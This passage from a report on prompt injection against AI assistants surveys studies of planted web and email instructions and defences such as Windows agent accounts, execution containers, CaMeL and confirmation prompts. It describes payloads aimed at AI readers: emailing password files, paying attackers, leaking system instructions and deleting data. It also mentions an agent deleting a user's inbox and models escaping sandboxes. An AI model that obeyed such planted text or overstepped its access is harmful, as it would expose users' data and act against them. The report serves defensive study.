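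| Study | What it covered | What the researchers found | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Repeated scans of an archive with 2–3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot | No total published; malicious cases up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected servers | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages | 81 of 5,200 laboratory runs; no real victims |
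| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 12 cases described; no total published | None confirmed |
| Microsoft | 60 days of AI-related links in email | 50 examples from 31 companies | Varied by assistant; no affected user described |

In the Common Crawl part of their data, Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about 8 pages in every million. The largest group in the full collection, 8,469 instructions, was meant to make a model produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. Another 4,093 told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. Only 13 were meant to obtain data, nine of them the system's standing instructions and four of them secrets.

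Website operators had written more than three quarters of the instructions themselves. Much of this planted text therefore comes from a dispute between websites and the companies that copy their content, and has little to do with people's phones.

Google saw a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI away. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were attempts to obtain data. One of these, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, told an AI to email out a computer's password file and login keys. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

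The 32 percent rise in malicious cases is hard to interpret without a total, because it could be an increase from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Unit 42 found pages with a clearer criminal purpose. One, which it first reported in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Another contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists further examples from live sites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal the keys programs use to access online services.

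None of this shows that an attack worked. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use, although one of its headings calls the glasses advert the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. A hidden instruction to an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if whoever wrote it was joking. Data destruction made up 14.2 percent of Unit 42's cases, the second-largest share after irrelevant output at 28.6 percent. Google found similar commands and thought they were unlikely to succeed.

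Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found and tested whether 13 models would follow them when asked to summarise the pages, each presented in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 1.6 percent of runs. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8 percent of runs, while closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it. The models had no tools or private data, so the test measured how ordinary planted text affects a summary. A skilled attacker would probably succeed more often.

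The web scans would also miss many attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known English phrases, and a site can show an instruction only to AI visitors. More fundamentally, the attacks on Gemini and Copilot came through invitations, notifications and emails, which a public web archive doesn't collect.

### Attempts directed at users and their agents

The instructions described in Microsoft's report of 10 February 2026 all came from real businesses, which had put them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of these links arrived by email. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, so a company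 needs no expertise to use them.

These are attempts to influence real users, but Microsoft doesn't document any user whose assistant's memory actually changed. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It gives administrators a way to find employees who clicked such links, but it didn't publish the number of clicks.

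Criminals have also started to write phishing emails that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes messages that the security company Barracuda reported on 7 October. One had a password-protected attachment for the person and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the message. In another, the hidden text told the assistant to add an urgent task to its summary, asking the reader to change a supplier's payment details. As with Yair's forged messages, the victim would carry out the harmful step. Arntz doesn't say how many emails were found or identify a confirmed victim, and notes that the hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the assistant prepares an email.

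*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The report is evidence that criminals are interested in the attacks, but it doesn't show that any have succeeded.

The best-documented attempt to get data came from a large company, Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026, it admitted that its command-line tool, which developers and their agents use to manage cloud services, had returned instructions addressed to AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that these included requests for the computer's login name, its public internet address and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop.

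The developer who found the text sent no data. No evidence has emerged that any agent complied, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received data, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack worked. The target was a developer's agent, not a phone assistant, but unlike the web scans, this case has an identified sender who admits what the text was for.

### Why so little confirmed harm?

Criminals may have easier methods. Google's explanation is that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that injection used to be difficult and hijacked systems often did not follow the attacker's instructions reliably. A fraudster who emails an employee directly has to fool one person. To work through an assistant, the fraudster also needs an employee who uses one, asks it a suitable question and has defences that miss the message. There were also fewer targets at first. Gruss told Goldman in June 2025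 that most large companies were still experimenting with agents.

The calendar researchers told Wired that almost anyone could write an injection, since theirs were in plain English. But Aim Labs' three months of work on Copilot suggest that finding one that gets past current defences can take much longer. The emails Barracuda found fit well with the explanation that criminals have cheaper methods. Adding hidden text to a phishing email takes almost no work, and the email can still fool a person if the assistant ignores it. If this explanation is right, hidden instructions should become common in ordinary phishing before criminals develop attacks that depend on an assistant alone. Email providers could test this by publishing the share of phishing messages that contain hidden instructions each month. Prices on criminal forums would also be useful evidence, because buyers are unlikely to keep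 paying for tools that don't work.

Another possibility is that companies fixed the flaws before criminals could learn about them. Google and Microsoft had fixed the calendar, notification and EchoLeak flaws by the time the details came out, which would have stopped anyone from copying the published attacks. But this doesn't explain why nobody found the flaws independently. The notification flaw stayed open for up to 89 days after Yair reported it, and for an unknown time before that.

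If Wen is right that nobody exploited the calendar flaws, early fixes also can't explain why criminals left delayed tool invocation alone, because the technique had been public for about a year when the calendar researchers used it. Grok, xAI's assistant, offers a more recent test. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a web page could make Grok leak a user's chats and other personal data, and that the attack still worked when the details were published in August, even though the researcher had warned of it in June. If secrecy had been holding criminals back, xAI's logs should show attempts soon after publication.

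Companies may have missed attacks because their logging was poor. A log entry such as "opened web address" doesn't help much unless the log also records which email or notification was in the assistant's context at the time. Companies that kept such records could run today's classifiers over last year's messages and look for actions that followed suspicious ones. A finding of "no exploitation" would be informative only if they published how many accounts they examined, over what period, and how many planted test attacks the search caught. None of the statements about Gemini or Copilot included these figures.

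Victims may also have no way of knowing what happened. EchoLeak hid the source of its instructions, and someone who acts on a forged message from their manager may never connect it with Gemini. This would explain a lack of reports about theft much better than a lack of reports about device control, because people tend to notice when a window opens by itself or Zoom starts a call, even if they blame a fault. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that attacks on household devices are rare, but much weaker evidence that email theft is rare.

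Researchers could measure hidden theft with decoys. They could connect assistants to mailboxes containing fake passwords that appear nowhere else, publish the email addresses so that criminals write to them, and have the assistants summarise the mail every day. If someone tried one of the passwords, it must have leaked, even if the assistant kept no log. An identical set of mailboxes without assistants would show how often such passwords leak in other ways.

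Real attacks have probably been scarce so far mainly because attackers have easier methods. Poor logging and unaware victims could hide successful attacks, but they don't explain why the planted text on public web pages was so crude, since anyone can read those pages. Google and Microsoft could count the injected instructions that arrive in private emails and calendar invitations, since they run Gmail, Google Calendar and Outlook, but neither appears to have published such a count.

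## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Even if real attacks are rare, one successful attack can do a lot of damage when the assistant can read every file and unlock the front door. No classifier or trained model has stopped every injection, so some designers assume that a few will get through and limit in advance what the assistant can do. On Windows, Microsoft does this by giving an agent less access than its owner has.

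### A separate account on Windows

In October 2025, Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps and files. A program normally runs with all the rights of the person who starts it. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a design in which the agent instead gets its own standard account, and the owner shares files with that account much as they would with a relative who uses the same computer. The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, which limits how much of the owner's desktop it can see.

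The agent cannot open most of the owner's files, but Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six folders as exceptions: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In test versions since December 2025, Windows asks before an agent opens these folders, and the owner can choose for each agent whether Windows should always allow access, ask every time or refuse. The agent can also open anything that every user of the computer can open and use any app installed for everyone.

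This keeps the agent away from the places where browsers store logins and many programs store keys. But people keep their tax returns and family photographs in the six folders, and the agent can both read and change files there. The workspace also has no obvious safeguard to stop an agent that has opened a file from sending it over the internet.

The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can switch it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. That suits a company, where a specialist can decide for the staff. On a family computer, a parent who switches on the agent to try it also makes it available to the children, though the newer folder prompts give each person some control.

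Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or an app's interface can override the agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*, Microsoft says only people who understand these risks should turn the feature on. An agent running under a standard account can't change the system for all users, but malware it downloaded might still run with the agent's access, including to any folders the agent can open.

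Microsoft's principles are stricter than its description of the product. Under the principles, users approve every request for their data and every action, and Windows can verify an agent's activity with a tamper-evident log. But Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that Copilot Actions "may request" approval for sensitive steps. The agent's separate account makes a log more useful, because Windows can record that the agent, not the owner, deleted a file.

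### Microsoft's execution containers

The agent workspace was still in preview in June 2026, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a general release since. That month, Microsoft introduced a broader system called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October, according to Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026).

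With MXC, a developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations an agent may use. Windows enforces the policy, and the agent can't change it. Microsoft's announcement, reposted as *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The policy lets the agent edit the site's code but only read the live server's settings. If the agent tries to change those settings as a shortcut, the container blocks the change.

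MXC can apply the policy at different strengths. *Process isolation* puts a boundary around a single program and is fast enough for coding agents. *Session isolation* gives the agent its own user account and separates it from the owner's desktop, clipboard and input devices, although the first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

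A separate account is optional under MXC. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a scenario in which a coding agent runs in the user's own session. Windows can tag the agent's processes to identify its activity in a log, and containers can restrict the code it runs.

MXC matured quickly. In the notes to its June preview, Microsoft said that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat any of its profiles as a security boundary. The Windows version couldn't restrict an agent to particular internet hosts, but by October Microsoft was describing network destinations as something a policy controls. Tools for managing the policies across a company came later. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that on 17 November Microsoft presented controls that let administrators find 60 types of agent on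 employees' computers and restrict the ones they haven't approved.

An access policy works best when the agent doesn't need access to what the attacker wants. An agent that edits a website doesn't need the owner's email, so the developer can deny it access to email. But an email assistant has to read the mailbox and contact the mail server, and a policy that permits both also permits a hijacked assistant to mail the owner's messages to a stranger. EchoLeak also succeeded through a permitted destination, Microsoft Teams, which was on Copilot's list.

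### OpenClaw and the owner's full rights

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta director's inbox, took the opposite approach. It is open-source software that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to its documentation in early 2026, when the owner was talking to it, its tools by default ran directly on the computer with full access. Owners could turn on a sandbox if they knew they needed one.

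In January 2026, Matvey Kukuy, who heads the security company Archestra, reported getting the agent to hand over a private key from the computer it was running on. He sent an email containing an injected instruction to a mailbox connected to the agent, then asked the agent to check the mail. Kukuy gave no success rate, so his demonstration shows only that the attack could work.

A Windows agent account would probably have protected that key, because such keys are usually stored outside the six shared folders, but it wouldn't have protected a list of passwords saved in Documents. A container wouldn't have protected the Meta director's inbox either, because managing her mail was part of the agent's job.

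According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, Microsoft helped build a Windows app for OpenClaw, whose main components can now run inside Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) on Windows. Millward also lists OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot among the agents that support MXC, and says Anthropic's Claude Code will follow. Someone who installs OpenClaw on another system without a container still depends on the model's judgement.

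### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Windows can refuse an agent access to a folder, but the check takes no account of whose words led the agent there. That is Hardy's confused deputy again. A design called CaMeL addresses it by keeping the user's words and strangers' words apart from the start. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, published it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, and has four parts:

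1. **A planner.** This model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the language Python, that fixes which tools to call and in what order.
2. **A reader.** When the program needs something from a piece of prose, such as a date in an email, it passes the text to a second model. The reader has no tools. It can only return a value of the kind the program asked for.
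3. **An interpreter.** Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it. If the program combines two values, the result carries both labels.
4. **A policy.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that people have written. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The planner never receives the tools' output. It can write "take the address from the meeting notes and send the file there" without access to the address itself.

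#### The poisoned invitation again

Suppose an assistant built this way had received the calendar invitation that opened the window in Tel Aviv. The owner asks what is on the calendar today. The planner writes a two-step program that fetches the day's events and displays them. The interpreter runs it, and the owner sees the events on the screen, including the attacker's strange title.

Then the owner says "thanks". In the real attack, Gemini's orchestrator had the attacker's title in its context and launched the Home agent. CaMeL's planner has only the owner's words, which contain no request, so nothing in its input calls for a tool. Rewording the title doesn't help the attacker, because the planner never receives it. Adaptive attacks, which beat most of the filters and trained defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, therefore can't use the title to influence the planner.

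The protection depends on whether the planner receives earlier answers. Many chat products add each answer to the conversation so that the model can refer back to it. If the developer did this with the displayed list of events, the title would reach the planner, and delayed tool invocation might work again.

A subtler attacker leaves the plan alone and changes the data it uses. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the budget to the address in the 11:00 invitation, where the attacker has put their own address. The planner writes a sensible program that finds the event, has the reader extract the address, finds the budget, and sends it. Every step matches the owner's request, so an assistant with separate models but no labels would send the budget to the attacker.

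CaMeL's interpreter labels the address as coming from an outsider's invitation and the budget as readable by certain colleagues. A policy might allow a file to be sent only to an address the user typed or to somebody who may already read the file. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user. In the terms Apple's engineers use, separating the planner from the reader prevents action poisoning, while the labels and policies deal with data poisoning.

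#### What it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software and 629 tests in which an attacker has planted instructions. In the June 2025 version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. CaMeL's figure in the first version was 67 percent.

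The researchers describe this as "provable security". The guarantee covers the actions that the policies govern, and it holds even if an attacker completely controls the reader. It doesn't ensure that the policies are right. The researchers wrote policies for the known set of tools in AgentDojo. A phone maker would have to write them for thousands of apps and keep them current, or rely on each app's developer to do it.

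CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling in the median task. Some of the extra tokens are used to correct programs that fail, which is harder because the planner has no access to the data. Slower and more expensive replies might be tolerable in an assistant that answers questions about a calendar. If the assistant runs on a phone's own small model, writing correct programs could be a larger obstacle than speed or expense.

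#### From tools to screens

A phone assistant that operates apps by looking at the screen is harder to fit into this design because it normally chooses each tap after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have the planner write out the whole task in advance, with branches for the screens that might appear. A separate component looks at the screen and reports which branch applies.

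Foerster and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, where it kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. That is a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can still change the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch, which the researchers call *branch steering*. For example, a fake "update required" button could send the agent down a route the planner intended for a real update.

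Google chose a looser arrangement for Chrome's agent, which it began offering to some US subscribers in January 2026. The main model reads web pages. A second model, which sees a description of each proposed action but not the pages, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. Chrome also limits the agent to websites related to the task. Google acknowledged CaMeL as one of the inspirations. The agent can react to what it finds, so it loses much less usefulness, but the veto relies on a model's judgement and carries no guarantee. The veto also resembles the check that Yair inferred in Gemini, which he bypassed by changing what the action appeared to follow from.

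### The Rule of Two at the front door

A developer can apply Meta's Agents Rule of Two without an interpreter, just by checking whether an agent combines all three of the rule's properties in one session.

An assistant that reads its owner's email and can unlock the front door has all three properties. It reads text that strangers wrote, it has access to a private mailbox and a sensitive system (the lock), and it can change something by unlocking the door. The developer therefore has to remove one of these properties or have a person supervise the assistant.

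To remove the untrustworthy input, an email assistant would have to read mail only from trusted senders. This helps against strangers, but an attacker may control a friend's account, and a friend's message may quote a stranger's. Removing the private data would mean removing the user's email, which the assistant needs to do its job.

Splitting the work between sessions is easier. In one session, the assistant reads mail and has no access to the lock or any other tool that can take action. When the owner says "unlock the front door", the software starts another session, whose context contains only that request and the description of the lock. An instruction hidden in an email then can't operate the lock, even when the owner says "thanks" after a summary.

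The split works only if no text written by a stranger passes between the sessions. If both sessions load the same long-term memory, an attacker could use the first to plant an instruction for the second. Yair's false memory and the timer label in Apple's talk show that such an instruction can be carried by something that looks harmless. The software that decides which session to use must also base its decision on the owner's words, not on the assistant's summary of them.

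Some requests need everything at once, such as "let the plumber in when he emails to say he's outside". This feature only works if the email can influence the lock. The rule therefore requires supervision, and the natural way to provide it is for the assistant to ask the owner when the email arrives. The owner could check the doorbell camera before answering, since an attacker who forged the email couldn't easily fake the video.

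Counting properties is simple enough for a product team to use, but it treats very different risks alike. Meta's original diagram labelled agents with only two of the properties as safe. Willison objected that some of these agents can still do harm, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". CaMeL makes finer distinctions because it examines each value, but a company that could adopt Meta's rule next week would have to rebuild its assistant to use CaMeL.

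### What a confirmation has to show

Both designs end up asking the user when the rules can't settle a case. Yair had defeated Gemini's spoken confirmation by hiding the real question from the listener, so a confirmation has to be more than a sentence that the model produces. To give the owner a fair chance of noticing an attack, it would need at least the following:

- **A source the model can't control.** The operating system should display or speak the question, in a fixed form and in the owner's language.
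- **The real details.** It should take them from the pending tool call. For a message, that means the phone number or address as well as the name. For a web address, it means the final destination after any redirects.
- **The origin of the request.** "An email from an unknown sender led to this action" tells the owner more than a general warning. CaMeL's labels could supply this line, whereas an assistant that mixes everything in one context has no reliable way to produce it.
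- **An answer that fits only this question.** A button that says "Unlock front door" is better than a "yes" that could answer something else. If the details change after the owner approves, the approval should lapse.

European payment rules already apply this last principle. When someone approves an online transfer, the bank must show the amount and the recipient. The approval code is valid only for that amount and recipient, so a thief who changes either one needs a new approval.

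Confirming an action is harder by voice. A driver can't read a phone number on a screen, and hearing one read out may not help much. The operating system could require a specific phrase that the owner is unlikely to say by accident, such as "unlock the door". It could also delay less urgent actions until the owner next picks up the phone.

#### When people stop reading

An accurate confirmation request still doesn't protect an owner who approves it out of habit. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues studied how users responded to the list of permissions that Android then showed before installing an app. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list, and 3 percent of online survey respondents answered all the comprehension questions correctly.

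Better warning design can make a large difference. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used data from more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users continued past warnings about a website's security certificate about 70 percent of the time, and Firefox users about 33 percent. Differences in wording, layout and number of clicks probably account for part of that gap. For malware and phishing warnings, the rate was below a quarter in both browsers, so people evidently do heed some warnings.

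Agents ask for permission much more often than browsers show warnings. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. In February, it had reported that new users let the tool act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, so some of them had moved from approving each step to watching the tool as it worked.

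Most of the requests were probably fine, so a 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. It matters more how often they approve a harmful request that arrives among many harmless ones. To measure that, researchers would have to plant harmful requests in people's ordinary work. The attacker benefits when harmful requests are rare. Someone who receives 20 requests a day and one attack a year will see about 7,300 requests for each attack, and approving them will have been right nearly every time.

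Some products let users turn off approval prompts. The October 2026 tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* covers a Windows setting that lets Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft's Copilot app, act on the user's behalf automatically. If an assistant asks for approval of every action, users who tire of the prompts will find such settings and may stop it from asking at all.

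The more promising remedy is to ask the user for permission less often. Anthropic found in its own use of Claude Code that a sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent, because the tool no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't reach anything important. An assistant on a phone could similarly read the calendar or dim a lamp without asking, and request permission only for actions such as unlocking the front door. The remaining requests would then be rare enough for the user to notice.

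### What still gets through

The table applies three of these measures to attacks like those on Gemini and Copilot. The entries are inferences from how the measures work, not test results.

| Attack | Restricted account or container | CaMeL | Confirmation by the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window after "thanks" | Stops it only if the policy excludes the smart home | Stops it if the planner never receives the event title | Stops it if the owner reads the question |
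| Leaking data through an image's address | Stops it only if no permitted service passes the data on | Stops it if the policy also covers images in answers | Little help, as software rarely asks before loading an image |
| A forged message from a manager | No effect | No effect on the words | No effect, as the assistant only speaks |
| Steering a choice with a planted review | No effect | No effect if the policy allows every option | The owner sees the choice but not the reason |

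The forged message is the clearest gap. CaMeL's reader has no tools, but a model still has to summarise the email, and an injected instruction can make the summary false. Debenedetti and colleagues say that their design doesn't cover attacks that change only the text the user receives. An assistant could reduce the danger by showing where each sentence came from. If Gemini had shown that the supposed manager's words came from an unknown number, the victim would have had a reason to doubt them.

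A planted review is harder to deal with, because the assistant has to use reviews to do its job. If the owner asks for a table at the best-reviewed restaurant nearby, the assistant is supposed to choose based on strangers' opinions. The attacker can influence which restaurant it books but can't make it do anything else. The harm is small when the owner wants dinner, but larger when the owner asks for the most reliable locksmith.

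Attackers can also exploit conditions in a plan. The instruction "If my last meeting ends after six, turn on the boiler at five" lets anyone who can send an invitation turn on the boiler by scheduling a late meeting. In CaMeL's strict mode, the interpreter treats an action as depending on the data that decided the condition, so a policy could require approval. This would mean more interruptions to a household routine even when nobody is attacking it.

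Loose policies could undo much of the protection that other safeguards provide. An owner who chooses "always allow" for the six Windows folders has consented in advance to whatever a hijacked agent does there. A rule that lets the assistant write only to people in the contacts list fails if an attacker adds a contact. Even a good policy can leave small leaks. If an assistant fetches a web page once for each digit of a secret number, anyone who counts the requests learns how many digits the number has, even though no request contains it.

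### Is separation too strict to be useful?

An obvious objection to these designs is that people want an assistant that can react to what it reads. An assistant can't turn "Deal with the emails from my landlord" into a fixed program before reading the emails, because they determine what needs doing. CaMeL failed AgentDojo tasks of this kind, in which the user asks the agent to carry out instructions found in a message. Companies advertise tasks that are more like Apple's party-planning demonstration than a two-step program.

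The designers can answer that such requests are fewer than they seem. CaMeL lost seven percentage points on AgentDojo, and many ordinary requests, such as adding an event, reading out a message or turning off the lights, already state what should happen. Assistants could run these under strict separation and treat open-ended requests differently. For the landlord's emails, the reader could list the requests they contain and show them to the owner, who would pick which to act on. The planner could then treat each choice as a request from the owner. This takes the owner a little more work, but the assistant never acts directly on instructions in the landlord's email.

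A second approach accepts that assistants will be able to do less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and ensuring that untrusted text an agent has read can't trigger any action with serious consequences.

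This is good advice for a company that builds an agent to sort invoices. It is harder for Google, Microsoft and Apple to follow, because their assistants are meant to handle many kinds of tasks. But a general assistant doesn't need the same freedom in every part of the phone. It could improvise when booking restaurants, where a mistake spoils an evening, and follow fixed plans for the door lock, the bank and the password manager. Foerster's result suggests that such rules would hamper screen-operating agents most, which is another reason for app developers to publish functions that an operating system can check.
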